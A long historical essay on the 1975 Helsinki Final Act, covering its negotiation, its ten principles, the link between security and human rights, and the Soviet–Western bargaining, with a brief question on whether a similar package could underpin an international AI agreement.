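# The Helsinki Final Act's package of security and human-rights commitments, and whether an AI agreement could copy it

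## The 1975 conference in Helsinki and its setting

*The Helsinki Final Act*, also called the Helsinki Accords, concluded the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Thirty-five states signed it in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. They promised not to violate one another's frontiers, to give notice of large military exercises, to co-operate in trade and science, and to respect human rights. The Act is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it. The signatories continued to meet to review their compliance, and in 1995 the conference became a permanent body, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

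### A continent without a peace treaty

The war in Europe ended in 1945, but the victors never agreed on a peace treaty with Germany. By 1949 there were two German states, the Federal Republic in the west and the German Democratic Republic in the east, with West Berlin a Western enclave inside the eastern one. Poland's border had moved west to the rivers Oder and Neisse, onto land that had been German. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Two military alliances, NATO led by the United States and the Warsaw Pact led by the Soviet Union, faced each other across the middle of the continent. Governments worked within the postwar borders in practice, but no general settlement had confirmed them.

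Because there was no peace treaty, the Soviet government repeatedly asked for a European security conference, as Brown and Romano (2015) recount in *Forty years later, the signing of the Helsinki Final Act...*. A fact sheet that American officials wrote just before the summit, *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975), dates the first request to 10 February 1954. Western governments showed little interest for fifteen years. Even in December 1969, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee saw the idea as "an instrument of propaganda", according to a chronology from King's College London.

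By then détente had begun, an easing of tension between the two blocs that dated from the late 1960s. Brown and Romano report that historians now distinguish the détente of the superpowers, who aimed to stabilise a divided Europe, from that of the Western Europeans, who hoped to overcome the division gradually through trade and contact between people. The two aims often conflicted. President Nixon's administration had little interest in the conference and treated it as a bargaining chip in its dealings with Moscow. The nine members of the European Community cared much more about it, and Brown and Romano rate their influence on the negotiations above that of either superpower.

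On 17 March 1969 the Warsaw Pact, whose troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous summer, renewed the proposal from Budapest. Bürgisser and Zala's *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, a 2026 collection of 104 diplomatic documents, shows that French diplomats read the appeal as an attempt to make the West "turn the page" on that invasion. Finland offered Helsinki as a meeting place and added that attending would not amount to recognising anything. Most Western and neutral capitals insisted that the United States take part.

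NATO accepted in December 1969 on the condition that West Germany first conclude treaties with its eastern neighbours, that the four occupying powers then reach an agreement on Berlin, and that talks begin on cutting conventional forces. Over the next three years it got most of this. West Germany signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in August and December 1970 and accepted the Oder–Neisse line as Poland's western border. The four powers signed their Berlin agreement in September 1971, and it took effect in June 1972. By December of that year, Brown and Romano point out, legally binding bilateral treaties had recognised all the borders in question. The diplomats who met in Helsinki were therefore not going to decide where Europe's frontiers ran, but Moscow still lacked the whole continent's joint, public assent to them.

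### The preparatory talks and the consensus rule

Ambassadors began meeting on 22 November 1972 in the students' union building of the Helsinki University of Technology to settle an agenda, which took them 199 days. Brian Fall, the deputy head of the British delegation, recalled that the Soviet side had wanted the talks to last about a week and a half. *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020), an account by the British Foreign Office's historians which includes his recollection, attributes the delay to a deliberate Western tactic. Western governments would not commit to a conference until the preparatory talks had secured room for detailed discussion of subjects such as the movement of people and ideas. The Soviet negotiators fought for a narrower agenda but gave way when they saw that there would otherwise be no conference. This account relies largely on the British diplomats who took part, and it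 presents them favourably. But the Canadian delegation, in papers that Bürgisser and Zala print, also judged that the West had gained more than had seemed possible at the start.

The talks produced the *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), a twenty-page set of mandates and rules for the conference, commonly called the Blue Book. The historian Hakkarainen considers it essential to everything that followed. The ambassadors had sorted the agenda items into groups, which became known as "baskets".

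The Blue Book also required the conference to decide by consensus, which the negotiators defined as the absence of any objection that a representative expressed and submitted as an obstacle to the decision. This was slightly looser than unanimity, because there was no vote and a delegation that disliked a text could let it through, either silently or with a recorded reservation. Any delegation, whatever its size, could still block a text, and the conference could change the rule itself only by consensus.

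States took part "in conditions of full equality" and, formally, "outside military alliances", though they did not share the costs equally. Six large states paid 8.8 per cent each, and the smallest, such as Liechtenstein and the Holy See, paid 0.2 per cent. The Soviet Union could count on the regular support of only six other delegations, so the consensus rule protected it from being outvoted. The rule also exposed it to criticism from small states. Thomas Elliott, the British ambassador, found it "a stimulating experience" to hear Soviet diplomats defend their domestic policies in detail, in front of their allies, because Liechtenstein had criticised them.

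One small state, Malta, put the whole result in doubt for a while. Just as the ambassadors had agreed on all the major points, its delegation demanded that the conference admit the Arab states of the Mediterranean. Those states did not become participants, but several of them, along with Israel, later got a hearing. The Final Act also contains a short section on the Mediterranean, which *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (Bond, 2025) attributes to Maltese insistence.

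As a result, no one could outvote the Soviet Union on travel and information or West Germany on frontiers for the rest of the negotiation. Each side needed the other's consent for what it wanted most.

### Participants and stages

Thirty-three of the thirty-five participants were European, and the other two were the United States and Canada. Fifteen belonged to NATO and seven to the Warsaw Pact. The remaining thirteen included neutrals such as Switzerland, Austria, Sweden and Finland, non-aligned Yugoslavia, the Holy See, several microstates, and Spain, then under Franco's dictatorship. Albania and Andorra were the only European states that did not take part.

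The conference proper had three stages.

The foreign ministers met in Helsinki from 3 to 7 July 1973, adopted the Blue Book and made speeches. Sir Alec Douglas-Home, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons afterwards that there was now an agreed basis for tackling the questions of substance (Hansard, 1973). There was still little agreement on the substance. Bürgisser and Zala print a conversation from that week in which Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told his Canadian counterpart, Mitchell Sharp, that "wars were not caused by problems of marriages, visas, travel or tourism". Sharp answered that a durable peace required breaking down distrust through human contact.

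The Final Act was negotiated in Geneva from 18 September 1973 to 21 July 1975. More than 600 delegates and experts took part, and committees and subcommittees drafted the text basket by basket, putting square brackets around whatever they could not agree on. In June 1974, Swiss government diplomats thought the talks were in crisis. The talks moved forward partly because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted the conference to end with a summit of heads of state and government, which Western governments refused to promise until the Geneva texts satisfied them. The delegates settled the last substantive questions in June and early July 1975.

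The leaders, including Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford, met in Finlandia Hall in Helsinki from 30 July to 1 August 1975. The conference was held largely because there was no German peace treaty. The leaders signed the Final Act in alphabetical order of their countries' French names, so Helmut Schmidt of West Germany and Erich Honecker of East Germany (*Allemagne*) signed first.

### What the states signed

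The main commitments come in three baskets:

1. The security basket contains ten principles for relations between states, which cover frontiers, non-intervention and (as Principle VII) human rights, together with confidence-building measures, steps that make military activity less opaque without limiting forces, chiefly 21 days' notice of any exercise with more than 25,000 troops.
2. The second basket deals with economics, science, technology and the environment, and is meant to ease trade and joint projects between two very different economic systems.
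3. The humanitarian basket covers family visits and reunification, marriage between citizens of different states, travel, access to information, the working conditions of foreign journalists, and exchanges in culture and education.

Officials at the time often counted the follow-up provisions as a fourth basket. In these provisions, the states agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to exchange views on how they had carried out the Final Act, and to keep the same rules of procedure, including consensus.

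All of these commitments are "politically binding", which Bond notes is the participating states' own term. The governments solemnly promised to keep them but did not create obligations under treaty law, and parliaments did not have to ratify the text. In the closing clauses, the signatories declared the Final Act "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, under which states register their treaties. The American fact sheet in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library likened the document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and called it a statement of "political resolve", though one with considerable moral and political force.

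Although the Final Act was not legally binding, the states undertook in its tenth principle to "pay due regard to and implement" it. They had also ensured that a breach would be embarrassing. Their most senior leaders had signed in front of the world's press, each government had to publish the text at home and make it known as widely as possible, and all of them would have to meet in two years to discuss the results. In 1975 most Western commentators doubted that embarrassment would be enough to move a government that controlled its own newspapers, and this was a fair doubt.

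### First reactions in the West

Several Western publications were scathing about the conference. In April, a *Washington Post* editorial quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* asked whether any non-communist in the West could give a good reason for formalising such an unequal state of affairs. On 21 July, days before the signing, a *New York Times* editorial held that the conference "should not have happened" and urged the American government to withhold its signature, as the historian Morgan recounts. In reactions collected by another historian, Baudet, the *New York Times* called the document a sell-out that sanctioned the partition of Europe and brought nothing legally binding in return, the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether détente had turned the American president into the Soviet Union's chief apologist, and André Fontaine of *Le Monde* wrote of a "diplomatic gadget which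 no one will read". *Time* magazine suggested stage-show titles for the summit, including "The Decline of the West".

The opposition extended well beyond the press. In *Jerry, Don't Go*, Snyder describes protests from Americans of Eastern European descent and from members of Congress, who feared above all for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. She finds that a broader dispute over Ford's whole policy towards the Soviet Union lay behind the protests. Some of those involved in the negotiations also thought little of them. In August 1974 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the newly sworn-in Ford that the United States had "never wanted" the conference and that its document was "meaningless". In Geneva a young British diplomat, Roy Reeve, spent part of the last summer of the talks writing a parody called the "Ultimate Act", in which the signatories make clear that "they are not committed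 to anything".

The case that the Soviet Union had won was weaker on frontiers than it sounded. The borders had already been conceded in binding bilateral treaties before the conference opened. The Final Act makes frontiers inviolable, which rules out changing them by force, but West Germany insisted on a provision that states may change them peacefully and by agreement. Western delegations stated that their consent did not amount to formal recognition. The complaint that the West had received only unenforceable promises applied equally to Moscow, because the promises on frontiers and human rights were in the same non-binding document.

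The critics had a stronger case about the rights themselves. Nothing in the text could make a communist government honour them, and little in its past conduct suggested that it would. Thomas Delworth, who led the Canadian delegation, knew this and still thought the press had it wrong. He reported that the text as a whole, though sometimes "lumpy and elephantine", tended to favour the West, and that the Soviet leaders had invested too much in it to pretend later that it had never happened. In the summer of 1975 there was no evidence yet for that prediction. Ford was more cautious in Helsinki, saying that history would judge the conference "not by the promises we make but by the promises we keep". Ten years later Conine (1985), in *Soviets' Empty Promises on Rights*, applied Ford's standard and found that the Soviet Union had not kept its human-rights promises, though he did not think the exercise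 had been a mistake.

An agreement under which states limit advanced AI, monitor it or exchange information about it would need the signatures of authoritarian governments that are no keener to discuss how they treat their own citizens than Brezhnev's was. The 1975 package linked security assurances that such governments want with human-rights commitments that they do not want. Would a similar package persuade them to join an AI agreement, or would the human-rights commitments keep them out?

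## How the Final Act's text joins security and human rights

Readers often look for the Final Act's human-rights commitments in the third, humanitarian basket. Robertson (1977), in *The Helsinki Agreement and Human Rights*, called this a mistake, because the more important ones are in the security basket. That basket of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) opens with a declaration of ten principles to guide relations between the signatories, and human rights appear in the same list as frontiers and the use of force:

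- I. Sovereign equality, including each state's right to choose its own political system, laws and alliances
- II. No threat or use of force
- III. Inviolability of frontiers
- IV. Respect for each state's territorial integrity
- V. Settlement of disputes by peaceful means
- VI. Non-intervention in one another's internal affairs
- VII. Respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms
- VIII. Equal rights and self-determination of peoples
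- IX. Co-operation among states
- X. Fulfilment in good faith of obligations under international law

Much of the Final Act's content was already law. In *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act*, Sadigbayli (2022) traces the Act's principles to the United Nations Charter and argues that their non-binding form matters less than it seems, because states had already accepted a duty to respect them.

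Robertson points out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights lists things to which "everyone has the right", whereas the subject of nearly every sentence in the Final Act is the participating states, in the provisions on human rights as well as those on frontiers. Each government therefore promised thirty-four other governments that it would treat its own citizens in certain ways.

### Frontiers that no one may attack but neighbours may move

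In Principle III the states "regard as inviolable all one another's frontiers" and those of every other state in Europe, including Albania, which did not take part. They will refrain from "assaulting" these frontiers and from demanding any part of another signatory's territory, so a government can break this promise without using force. Sadigbayli reports that no earlier multilateral document had made the inviolability of frontiers a separate principle. In 1970 the United Nations had treated it as one aspect of the ban on force.

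Principle III's wording is less favourable to Moscow than the Soviet delegation's first draft, which Russell reprints in *The Helsinki Declaration* (1976). In that draft, the states would have declared the "existing frontiers in Europe" inviolable and agreed that peace depended on nobody encroaching on the "present frontiers". The final text omits both "existing" and "present", so it protects whatever frontiers the states have, including any that two neighbours have moved by agreement.

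The Russian version is as much an original as the English, but its wording differs slightly. The English word "assaulting" suggests force, which was why Western delegations wanted it. The Russian verb, *posyagat'*, is closer to "encroaching" and can cover more than an armed attack, so Soviet and Western officials each had a text that suited them.

Principle I, on sovereign equality, contains the sentence on peaceful change, which West Germany wanted so that reunification would remain possible. In it, the states "consider" that a frontier can move "by peaceful means and by agreement", provided that international law allows it. The West German delegation had asked for these words in Principle III or in a principle of their own, but the negotiators settled on Principle I. Sadigbayli thinks the compromise weakened the sentence, because the states promise not to assault frontiers but merely "consider"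 that frontiers can change. He also thinks the location is logical, because if moving a frontier is an exercise of sovereignty, every state concerned has to consent to it.

The two passages are compatible, but each side could quote the one that suited it. A Soviet newspaper could print Principle III as the West's acceptance of the postwar map. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, told his parliament a week before the signing that the conference "has not finalized the status quo in Europe", and he was right about the text. The declaration also leaves earlier rights and treaties untouched. France, Britain and the United States needed this because they and the Soviet Union still held special rights over Germany as its former occupiers.

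### Non-intervention beside human rights

The conflict between Principles VI and VII is harder to resolve. In Principle VI, the states renounce any intervention, "direct or indirect, individual or collective", in affairs within another signatory's domestic jurisdiction. They specifically rule out armed intervention, threats of armed intervention, "political, economic or other coercion", and help for terrorists or anyone trying to violently overthrow another state's regime.

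Principle VI applies to states "regardless of their mutual relations", so it covers allies as well as adversaries. That made it awkward for Moscow, which had justified the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia by claiming a right to act when socialism was in danger in an allied country. On 31 July 1975 Brezhnev told the summit that no one should dictate to other peoples how to manage their internal affairs. According to Russell, some listeners, including the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, thought he might be giving up the 1968 claim. Others heard a warning to the West not to press too hard on the humanitarian basket. Both readings are consistent with Brezhnev's words and with Principle VI.

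Robertson shows that the eight paragraphs of Principle VII are not equally strong. The states "will respect" human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief. But they undertake only to "promote and encourage" the effective exercise of the full range of civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights, which Robertson considers a good deal weaker than a promise to respect those rights.

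Three other passages in Principle VII add more than its opening does:

- The states call respect for human rights an "essential factor" for the peace and justice on which friendly relations depend. Bond reads into the principle an implied connection between a state's record on rights and the way other states treat it. Of all the sentences in the declaration, this one comes closest to explaining why human rights belong in a security text at all.
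- They confirm that each individual has a right "to know and act upon his rights and duties". Here the individual, who is mostly absent from the declaration, has a part to play. A citizen who compares the official text with official conduct is doing something that his government has recognised as his right.
- They promise to act in conformity with the Universal Declaration and to fulfil their obligations under agreements such as the International Covenants on Human Rights, two United Nations treaties of 1966, "by which they may be bound". The Soviet Union had ratified the Covenants and the United States had not, so on paper this sentence committed Moscow to more than Washington.

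The two principles were soon at issue in a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union. Early in 1977 President Jimmy Carter wrote to Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, and American diplomats asked the United Nations Commission on Human Rights to seek information about arrests in the Soviet Union. Moscow replied that these actions interfered in its internal affairs and violated the Final Act. Robertson, who had been director of human rights at the Council of Europe, thought no one should dismiss this argument without considering it, because the ban on "direct or indirect" intervention is very broad.

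Robertson's answer depends on the meaning of "domestic jurisdiction". Until 1945 international law, with rare exceptions, left a state's treatment of its own nationals to that state. Since then, he argues, a question has ceased to be purely domestic once a state has accepted international obligations on it, and the other parties have a legitimate interest in whether the state meets them. Soviet diplomats had used this kind of argument themselves. In 1946 Andrei Vyshinsky maintained that the UN Charter's protection of domestic jurisdiction did not stop the United Nations from discussing South Africa's treatment of its Indian population. Robertson concedes that the Final Act itself creates no legal obligations, but he thinks that a promise made so solemnly entitles each signatory to expect the others to keep it.

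The examples in Principle VI support him. They concern force, coercion and subversion, and a letter to a dissident or a question at a conference is none of these. The Soviet Union had a stronger case against economic pressure. The American Trade Act of 1974 made normal trade terms for communist countries depend on whether they let their citizens emigrate, and the text of Principle VI does not settle whether that was allowed. A Soviet lawyer could plausibly call it "economic or other coercion". An American lawyer could reply that the clause bans coercion only where a state uses it to subordinate another's sovereign rights "to their own interest", and that the emigrants gained from the condition, not the United States.

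The signatories took sixteen years to agree even that they could raise each other's human-rights records. In Moscow in October 1991, they declared that their human-rights commitments "do not belong exclusively to the internal affairs of the state concerned". Bond adds that Vladimir Putin has since returned to the older Soviet position that human rights are an internal matter.

### The rule that all ten apply equally

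An unnumbered sentence after Principle X governs the whole list: all ten principles are of primary significance, and the states will therefore apply them "equally and unreservedly", with "each of them being interpreted taking into account the others". SHR Monitor's *The Ten Fundamental Principles* (2026), a one-page guide, gives only the principles' titles and this rule.

The first half of the rule forbids ranking the principles, so a government may not treat frontiers as more important than human rights, or the reverse. West Germany had insisted on listing the ban on force before the inviolability of frontiers, as in its 1970 treaty with Moscow, and Sadigbayli sees a slight hierarchy in that order. Any such hierarchy would have to be reconciled with the word "equally" in the rule.

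The second half covers how governments should read a clause that seems to conflict with another. If a Soviet official read non-intervention as a ban on any foreign comment about political prisoners, human rights would no longer be a principle "guiding relations" between states, as the declaration calls it. If an American official read the human-rights principle as permission to use any pressure that works, the non-intervention principle would have no force. An interpretation that takes both into account allows governments to raise human rights with one another but forbids them to coerce. This is roughly Robertson's position and seems the best reading of the text, although no court or committee had the authority to impose it.

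The linking rule also served governments that worried mainly about territory. Principle VIII gives all peoples the right to determine their political status "when and as they wish", which alarmed states with restless minorities or disputed land, including Canada, which was thinking of Quebec. Cyprus, Greece, Spain, Romania and Poland would accept the text only with a safeguard for territorial integrity, and Sadigbayli finds that they sought a clear connection between all ten principles to strengthen that safeguard. In the final text, Principle VIII obliges the states to respect the norms on territorial integrity, and the equal-application rule stops anyone from reading self-determination by itself.

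Lawyers disagreed about what kind of force the ten principles have, but the disagreement matters less than it seems to because the principles apply equally. Helling (1980), in *U.S. Human Rights Policy Toward the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe*, compares the two superpowers' readings. Soviet legal writers emphasised sovereignty, frontiers and non-intervention, and presented the Final Act as evidence of customary law that bound every signatory. American officials held that the commitments were only moral and political. Helling argues that the Soviet reading would make the human-rights clause law along with the frontier clause, because the Final Act is a single instrument that no state may adopt selectively. Kiss and Dominick (1980), in *The International Legal Significance of the Human Rights Provisions*, regard the whole document as non-binding but "directive", and find that its human-rights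 provisions have the same legal nature as the rest. On either view, a government that insists on the promise about frontiers has to give equal weight to the promise about rights.

The rule covers only the ten principles. The second and third baskets are linked to the principles by their preambles, in which the states say that co-operation should take place "in full respect for the principles". Either side could use this link, too. In a discussion of a refused exit visa, a Western diplomat could invoke Principle VII, and his Soviet counterpart could invoke Principle VI.

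### National law and international obligations

In Principle I, the states promise to respect each other's right to determine their own laws and regulations. This gave a government that wanted to keep its citizens from leaving another clause to rely on. Taken alone, the clause would let an official answer any complaint about exit permits by citing the law that required them.

Principle X closes most of this gap. When states make laws or use any other sovereign right, it commits them to "conform with their legal obligations under international law", and to pay "due regard" to the Final Act and implement it.

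The change of verb affects how much a state must do. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes a right to leave one's country, so a state that has ratified it must bring its law into conformity. A promise that appears only in the Final Act, such as cheaper travel documents, carries the weaker requirement of "due regard" and implementation. A Soviet lawyer could therefore argue that national law still prevailed over the details of the humanitarian basket, but he could not easily argue this about the Covenants, which his government had ratified voluntarily.

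### Advance notice of military exercises

The confidence-building measures, in the second part of the security basket, are far more exact than the principles. States are to give 21 days' notice of exercises above a threshold of 25,000 troops, which includes amphibious and airborne forces. If a state arranges an exercise too late for that, it is to announce it as early as possible. The notice has to include the purpose of the exercise, the states taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates.

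The duty to report manoeuvres applies anywhere on a signatory's territory in Europe. But states whose territory extends beyond the continent, in practice the Soviet Union and Turkey, have to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of a frontier shared with or facing another European signatory. The Soviet army could therefore hold an exercise of any size deep inside Russia without telling anyone.

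Nearly everything else is optional. States "may" announce smaller exercises, and they may announce major troop movements "at their own discretion". They invite observers voluntarily, and the host decides how many may come and what they may see. Under the preamble to the measures, even prior notification rests on "a voluntary basis". The American delegation still worried that the repeated "will" sounded like treaty language and put on record that it did not consider the measures legally binding. Russell notes that no delegation objected.

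Exact numbers made compliance easy to check, and Russell could already report on it by mid-January 1976. The NATO allies had given notice of four manoeuvres and invited observers to one, but no Eastern European country accepted. On 4 January the Soviet Union announced that an exercise of "about 25,000 men" would begin in the Caucasus on 25 January, giving exactly the required 21 days' notice. It invited observers from Romania, Bulgaria, Yugoslavia, Greece and Turkey, and all five accepted. This suggests that Moscow took the precise commitments seriously, though the sample is small and covers only the first months, and reporting an exercise is much easier for a government than letting people emigrate. The states agreed on much stricter military measures in 1986.

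### Trade, families and information

The second basket is the most technical part of the Final Act. The states undertake to expand trade, improve conditions for foreign business representatives, encourage joint industrial projects, and co-operate on science, the environment, tourism and staff training. They promise to publish economic statistics regularly and quickly, including figures on production, national income and the budget. Eastern exporters cared most about most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning the trade terms that a country gives its best-treated partner. The states "recognize the beneficial effects" of this treatment but do not promise to grant it. The basket also includes a humanitarian commitment to help migrant workers bring their families to join them, "as far as possible".

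In the humanitarian basket the states deal with particular situations in which a government stands between people and something they want to do. Its provisions on families are the most detailed:

- On visits, the states will "favourably consider" applications to travel abroad to see relatives, handle them within a reasonable time, charge acceptable fees and give priority to cases of serious illness or death.
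- On reunification, they will treat applications "in a positive and humanitarian spirit". A family whose application fails may apply again, the authorities will reconsider it at "reasonably short intervals", and they will charge fees only if they say yes.
- On marriage, they will look favourably on requests from people who want to marry a citizen of another signatory, and on requests from couples who want to settle in either partner's country.

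Under the Final Act, applying for a family visit or reunification will not "modify the rights and obligations" of the applicant or the family. An applicant could read this as a promise that no one would lose a job or a flat because of a request to leave.

The passages on general travel are weaker. The states intend "gradually to simplify" their entry and exit procedures and to relax restrictions on foreigners' movements "with due regard to security requirements". Religious organisations that operate within their own country's constitutional framework may meet their counterparts abroad. This condition excludes any church that the state has refused to recognise.

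On information, the states will encourage imports of one another's newspapers, more places to buy them, and access to them in large public libraries. They will make it easier for foreign journalists to get visas, travel, bring in equipment and send out their reports. A state that expels an accredited journalist will give its reasons, and the journalist may ask it to reconsider. The states only "note the expansion" of foreign radio broadcasting and "express the hope" that it will continue, and they do not promise to stop jamming it. The rest of the basket covers exchanges in culture, education and science, including the training of translators.

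States can evade almost all of these commitments. A ministry can consider an application favourably and still refuse it, and "gradually" sets no deadline. The preamble on human contacts adds that the states concerned must settle these questions "under mutually acceptable conditions". But the procedural promises are harder to evade because outsiders can check whether an office charged a fee for a refusal, how long it took to decide on a deathbed visit, or whether an applicant lost his job.

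### Publication and follow-up

Two clauses near the end of the document attracted little notice in 1975 but mattered a great deal later. One required governments to publish the text. Robertson finds that Eastern governments publicised it much more widely than Western ones did, which he attributes to their satisfaction with the result on frontiers. In the United States, Russell recalls, the sixty-page document became available to the public only a week before the signing. Publication supports Principle VII's right to "know and act upon" one's rights, which is of little use to someone who has never seen them. Citizens' groups in the Soviet bloc later used the printed text to monitor their governments.

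The follow-up clause calls for an exchange of views at Belgrade on how the states have implemented the Final Act and how they might deepen their relations. This puts complaints about past conduct and new proposals on the same agenda. The clause guarantees little else. It sets 15 June 1977 for a preparatory meeting and leaves the main meeting to decide whether there will be others. Because decisions required consensus, any state could have ended the series at Belgrade by refusing another meeting.

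### No sanctions, no inspection, no suspension

The Final Act sets no penalty for breaking it. Kurt Waldheim, the United Nations secretary-general, told the leaders at the summit that it "provides for no enforcement mechanism". Switzerland had proposed a convention for the binding settlement of almost every kind of dispute, but the negotiators made no real progress on it and referred it to a later meeting of experts.

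The Final Act also doesn't provide for inspections. Observers attend a military exercise only if the host invites them, and a state that suspects an unannounced exercise has no right to send inspectors. The Act creates no body to receive human-rights complaints or visit prisons. In 1977 Robertson suggested that the CSCE states set up a committee to supervise the human-rights provisions, but he admitted that it was unrealistic to expect one soon.

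Finally, no clause allows a state to suspend one commitment because another state has broken a different one. In treaty law, a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend the treaty in whole or in part, but the Final Act is not a treaty. If anything, the equal-application rule weighs against suspension, because it obliges each state to apply all ten principles "unreservedly". A Western government that responded to the arrest of a dissident by withdrawing its assurance on frontiers would therefore have broken its own word. It could still complain in public and refuse to agree to anything new at the next meeting until the Soviet side had acted on its earlier promises.

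## Why the Soviet Union accepted the package

The Soviet leaders had asked for the conference and wanted it to produce a short declaration on frontiers and non-intervention, which heads of state would sign without much discussion. They got the declaration, but it included a human-rights principle and came with a humanitarian basket that their delegates had spent two years trying to shrink. They signed even though the consensus rule would have let them block both the principle and the basket.

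### What each side wanted

Moscow's main aim was recognition of the postwar frontiers. According to *Preparing for Helsinki*, British officials suspected that the Soviet Union also wanted to tighten its hold on Eastern Europe, weaken NATO, disrupt Western European integration and gain better access to Western technology. They distrusted Moscow, and in September 1971 Britain had expelled 105 Soviet officials to curb Soviet spying.

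Soviet sources indicate that economic need gave the government good reason to want calm relations with the countries that sold it pipes and grain. On 18 March 1975 Brezhnev met the party leaders of Poland, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Hungary and East Germany in Budapest. He spent more time on oil, grain and investment than on the conference, according to his assistant A. Alexandrov's *Record of Conversation of Brezhnev with Leaders of Fraternal Parties* (1975). He told them that the return on Soviet investment was falling, and that the country had to spend foreign currency on gas pipes because it did not have enough of its own. That same year Anatoly Chernyaev, deputy head of the International Department of the party's Central Committee, wrote privately about grain purchases from the West and the poor state of Soviet consumer goods, in entries later published as *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary,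 1975* (2015).

The nine European Community states wanted human contacts and freer information, and they wanted something they could show at home. Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Arthur Hartman, Kissinger's senior advisers on Europe, told him in *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Kissinger* (1974) that whether the humanitarian basket was acceptable would depend on what Western governments could present to their parliaments and voters as a tangible improvement. They thought two texts were indispensable, one on family visits and reunification and one on access to foreign books and periodicals. They also expected the West to need three or four items from a longer list, which included journalists' working conditions, religious contacts, foreign reading rooms and an end to radio jamming.

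Hans-Dietrich Genscher told the American, British and French foreign ministers in June 1974 that West Germany could not sign until the conference had settled the wording on peaceful changes of frontier. The draft allowed frontiers to change "only" in accordance with international law, peacefully and by agreement. The French minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, pointed out that this sounded like a restriction, when West Germany needed the text to permit such changes.

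The United States wanted very little from the conference. Kissinger told Genscher that month that its substance "bores me to death" and that he had not studied it. A week later he told his colleagues in Ottawa that he would be surprised if ten people still understood the document half an hour after its signing. But on 31 May 1974 he told President Nixon that the Americans were holding up the conference until Nixon reached Moscow, where he might get something in return in the separate talks on cutting troops in Central Europe. Nixon got no such concession, and Brezhnev told him in July that the question of troop cuts was not yet ripe. Kissinger's three remarks come from the American records published with Sonnenfeldt and Hartman's telegram.

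American indifference let Soviet diplomats treat the United States as a partner in managing the Europeans. American officials kept telling them that the humanitarian texts would not amount to much.

### The bargaining over manoeuvres and national laws

On 30 June 1974, Hartman told the Soviet official Georgy Korniyenko how the Europeans saw the bargain. At the preparatory talks, the West had agreed to draft the detailed principles Moscow wanted, and in return the Soviet side had agreed to draft proposals on human contacts. The Europeans now thought Moscow was not keeping its part. In May, the heads of the Nine's delegations had discussed a joint warning that they would adjourn the Geneva talks in July, possibly with no date for resuming them, unless there was progress soon.

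On military exercises the two sides were at least arguing about numbers. Kissinger summarised the positions for Nixon before the Moscow summit:

| | Western position, June 1974 | Soviet position, June 1974 | Final Act, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | about 50 days | 5–10 days | 21 days |
| Size of exercise | 10,000–12,000 troops | 40,000 troops | 25,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | all of it in Europe | 100 km along the western frontier | 250 km from the frontier |

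The American delegation believed that the Soviet negotiators feared the measure was a scheme for collecting intelligence. Lev Mendelevich, their spokesman on the subject, suggested that the measure could be strengthened if détente flourished for another five to seven years. The final figures fall between the two sides' positions, though those for notice and territory are closer to the Soviet position.

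The status of national law was harder to settle, because the two sides could not compromise on a number between their positions. Bulgaria had proposed a preamble to the humanitarian basket that referred to each state's "laws and customs". The West would not accept a clause that put a government's own regulations above the rest of the basket.

Kissinger and Gromyko then worked out a substitute and arranged for Finland to present it as its own. American officials gave Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, a step-by-step plan on 13 May. The Finns would introduce the proposal, and the Soviet delegation would comment on it, perhaps opposing it at first. The Americans would keep quiet at the conference so that their allies would not suspect a deal, and would argue for the proposal later in a private NATO meeting.

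The Finns proposed two texts on 5 June. One went into the declaration of principles and required the states to respect one another's right to determine their "legislative and regulatory systems". The other went into the preamble of the humanitarian basket and required co-operation to take place in full respect for those principles. The basket would no longer mention national laws directly, but only through its reference to the declaration.

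The Nine decided that the first text was "absolutely out of the question". They could see that the Soviet Union was involved in it, and they began to suspect American involvement too when a West German diplomat told them on 21 June about Kissinger's conversation with Genscher on the subject. The American delegates maintained that there was no understanding with Moscow, but there was one.

Other delegations changed the Finnish idea, but most of it survived. The Soviet negotiators let the sentence move from the principle on non-intervention to the one on sovereign equality, and "legislative and regulatory systems" became the milder "laws and regulations". Seven neutral and non-aligned states tried to assemble a package that also included the texts on families and printed information. The French delegation objected, with some justification, that this was not an exchange, since the West had never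 wanted either text and would be conceding both. Both texts are nevertheless in the signed Final Act, with Principle X as a counterweight.

The safeguard had a flaw from the Soviet point of view, because the Finnish preamble would refer to the human-rights principle as well as to non-intervention. On 11 June a West German official, Günther van Well, complained to Kissinger that Moscow wanted to carry non-intervention alone into the humanitarian basket. Kissinger replied that the preamble referred to all the principles and singled out none. The conference had not yet discussed the human-rights principle in detail, and Anatoly Kovalev, the chief Soviet negotiator, seems to have noticed the problem. Two weeks later he told the Americans that the whole operation could become "dangerous" if the delegates turned to human rights before they had approved the compromise.

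### Brezhnev's deadline

Nixon had promised Brezhnev in 1973 that the conference would finish by the end of that year. It was still going in June 1974, when Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that the delay was unjustified and that trivia were overshadowing the conference's main purpose. He also asked again for a summit.

Western governments saw that they could use a summit as a bargaining chip. Kissinger asked Genscher whether the allies meant "to sell a summit in return for Soviet concessions" or simply did not want one. Van Well answered that West Germany would go to a summit if it was satisfied on four matters: peaceful change of frontiers, the equal value of all the principles, confidence-building measures, and some concrete points on family reunions, family contacts and marriages. The Nine had agreed to this list.

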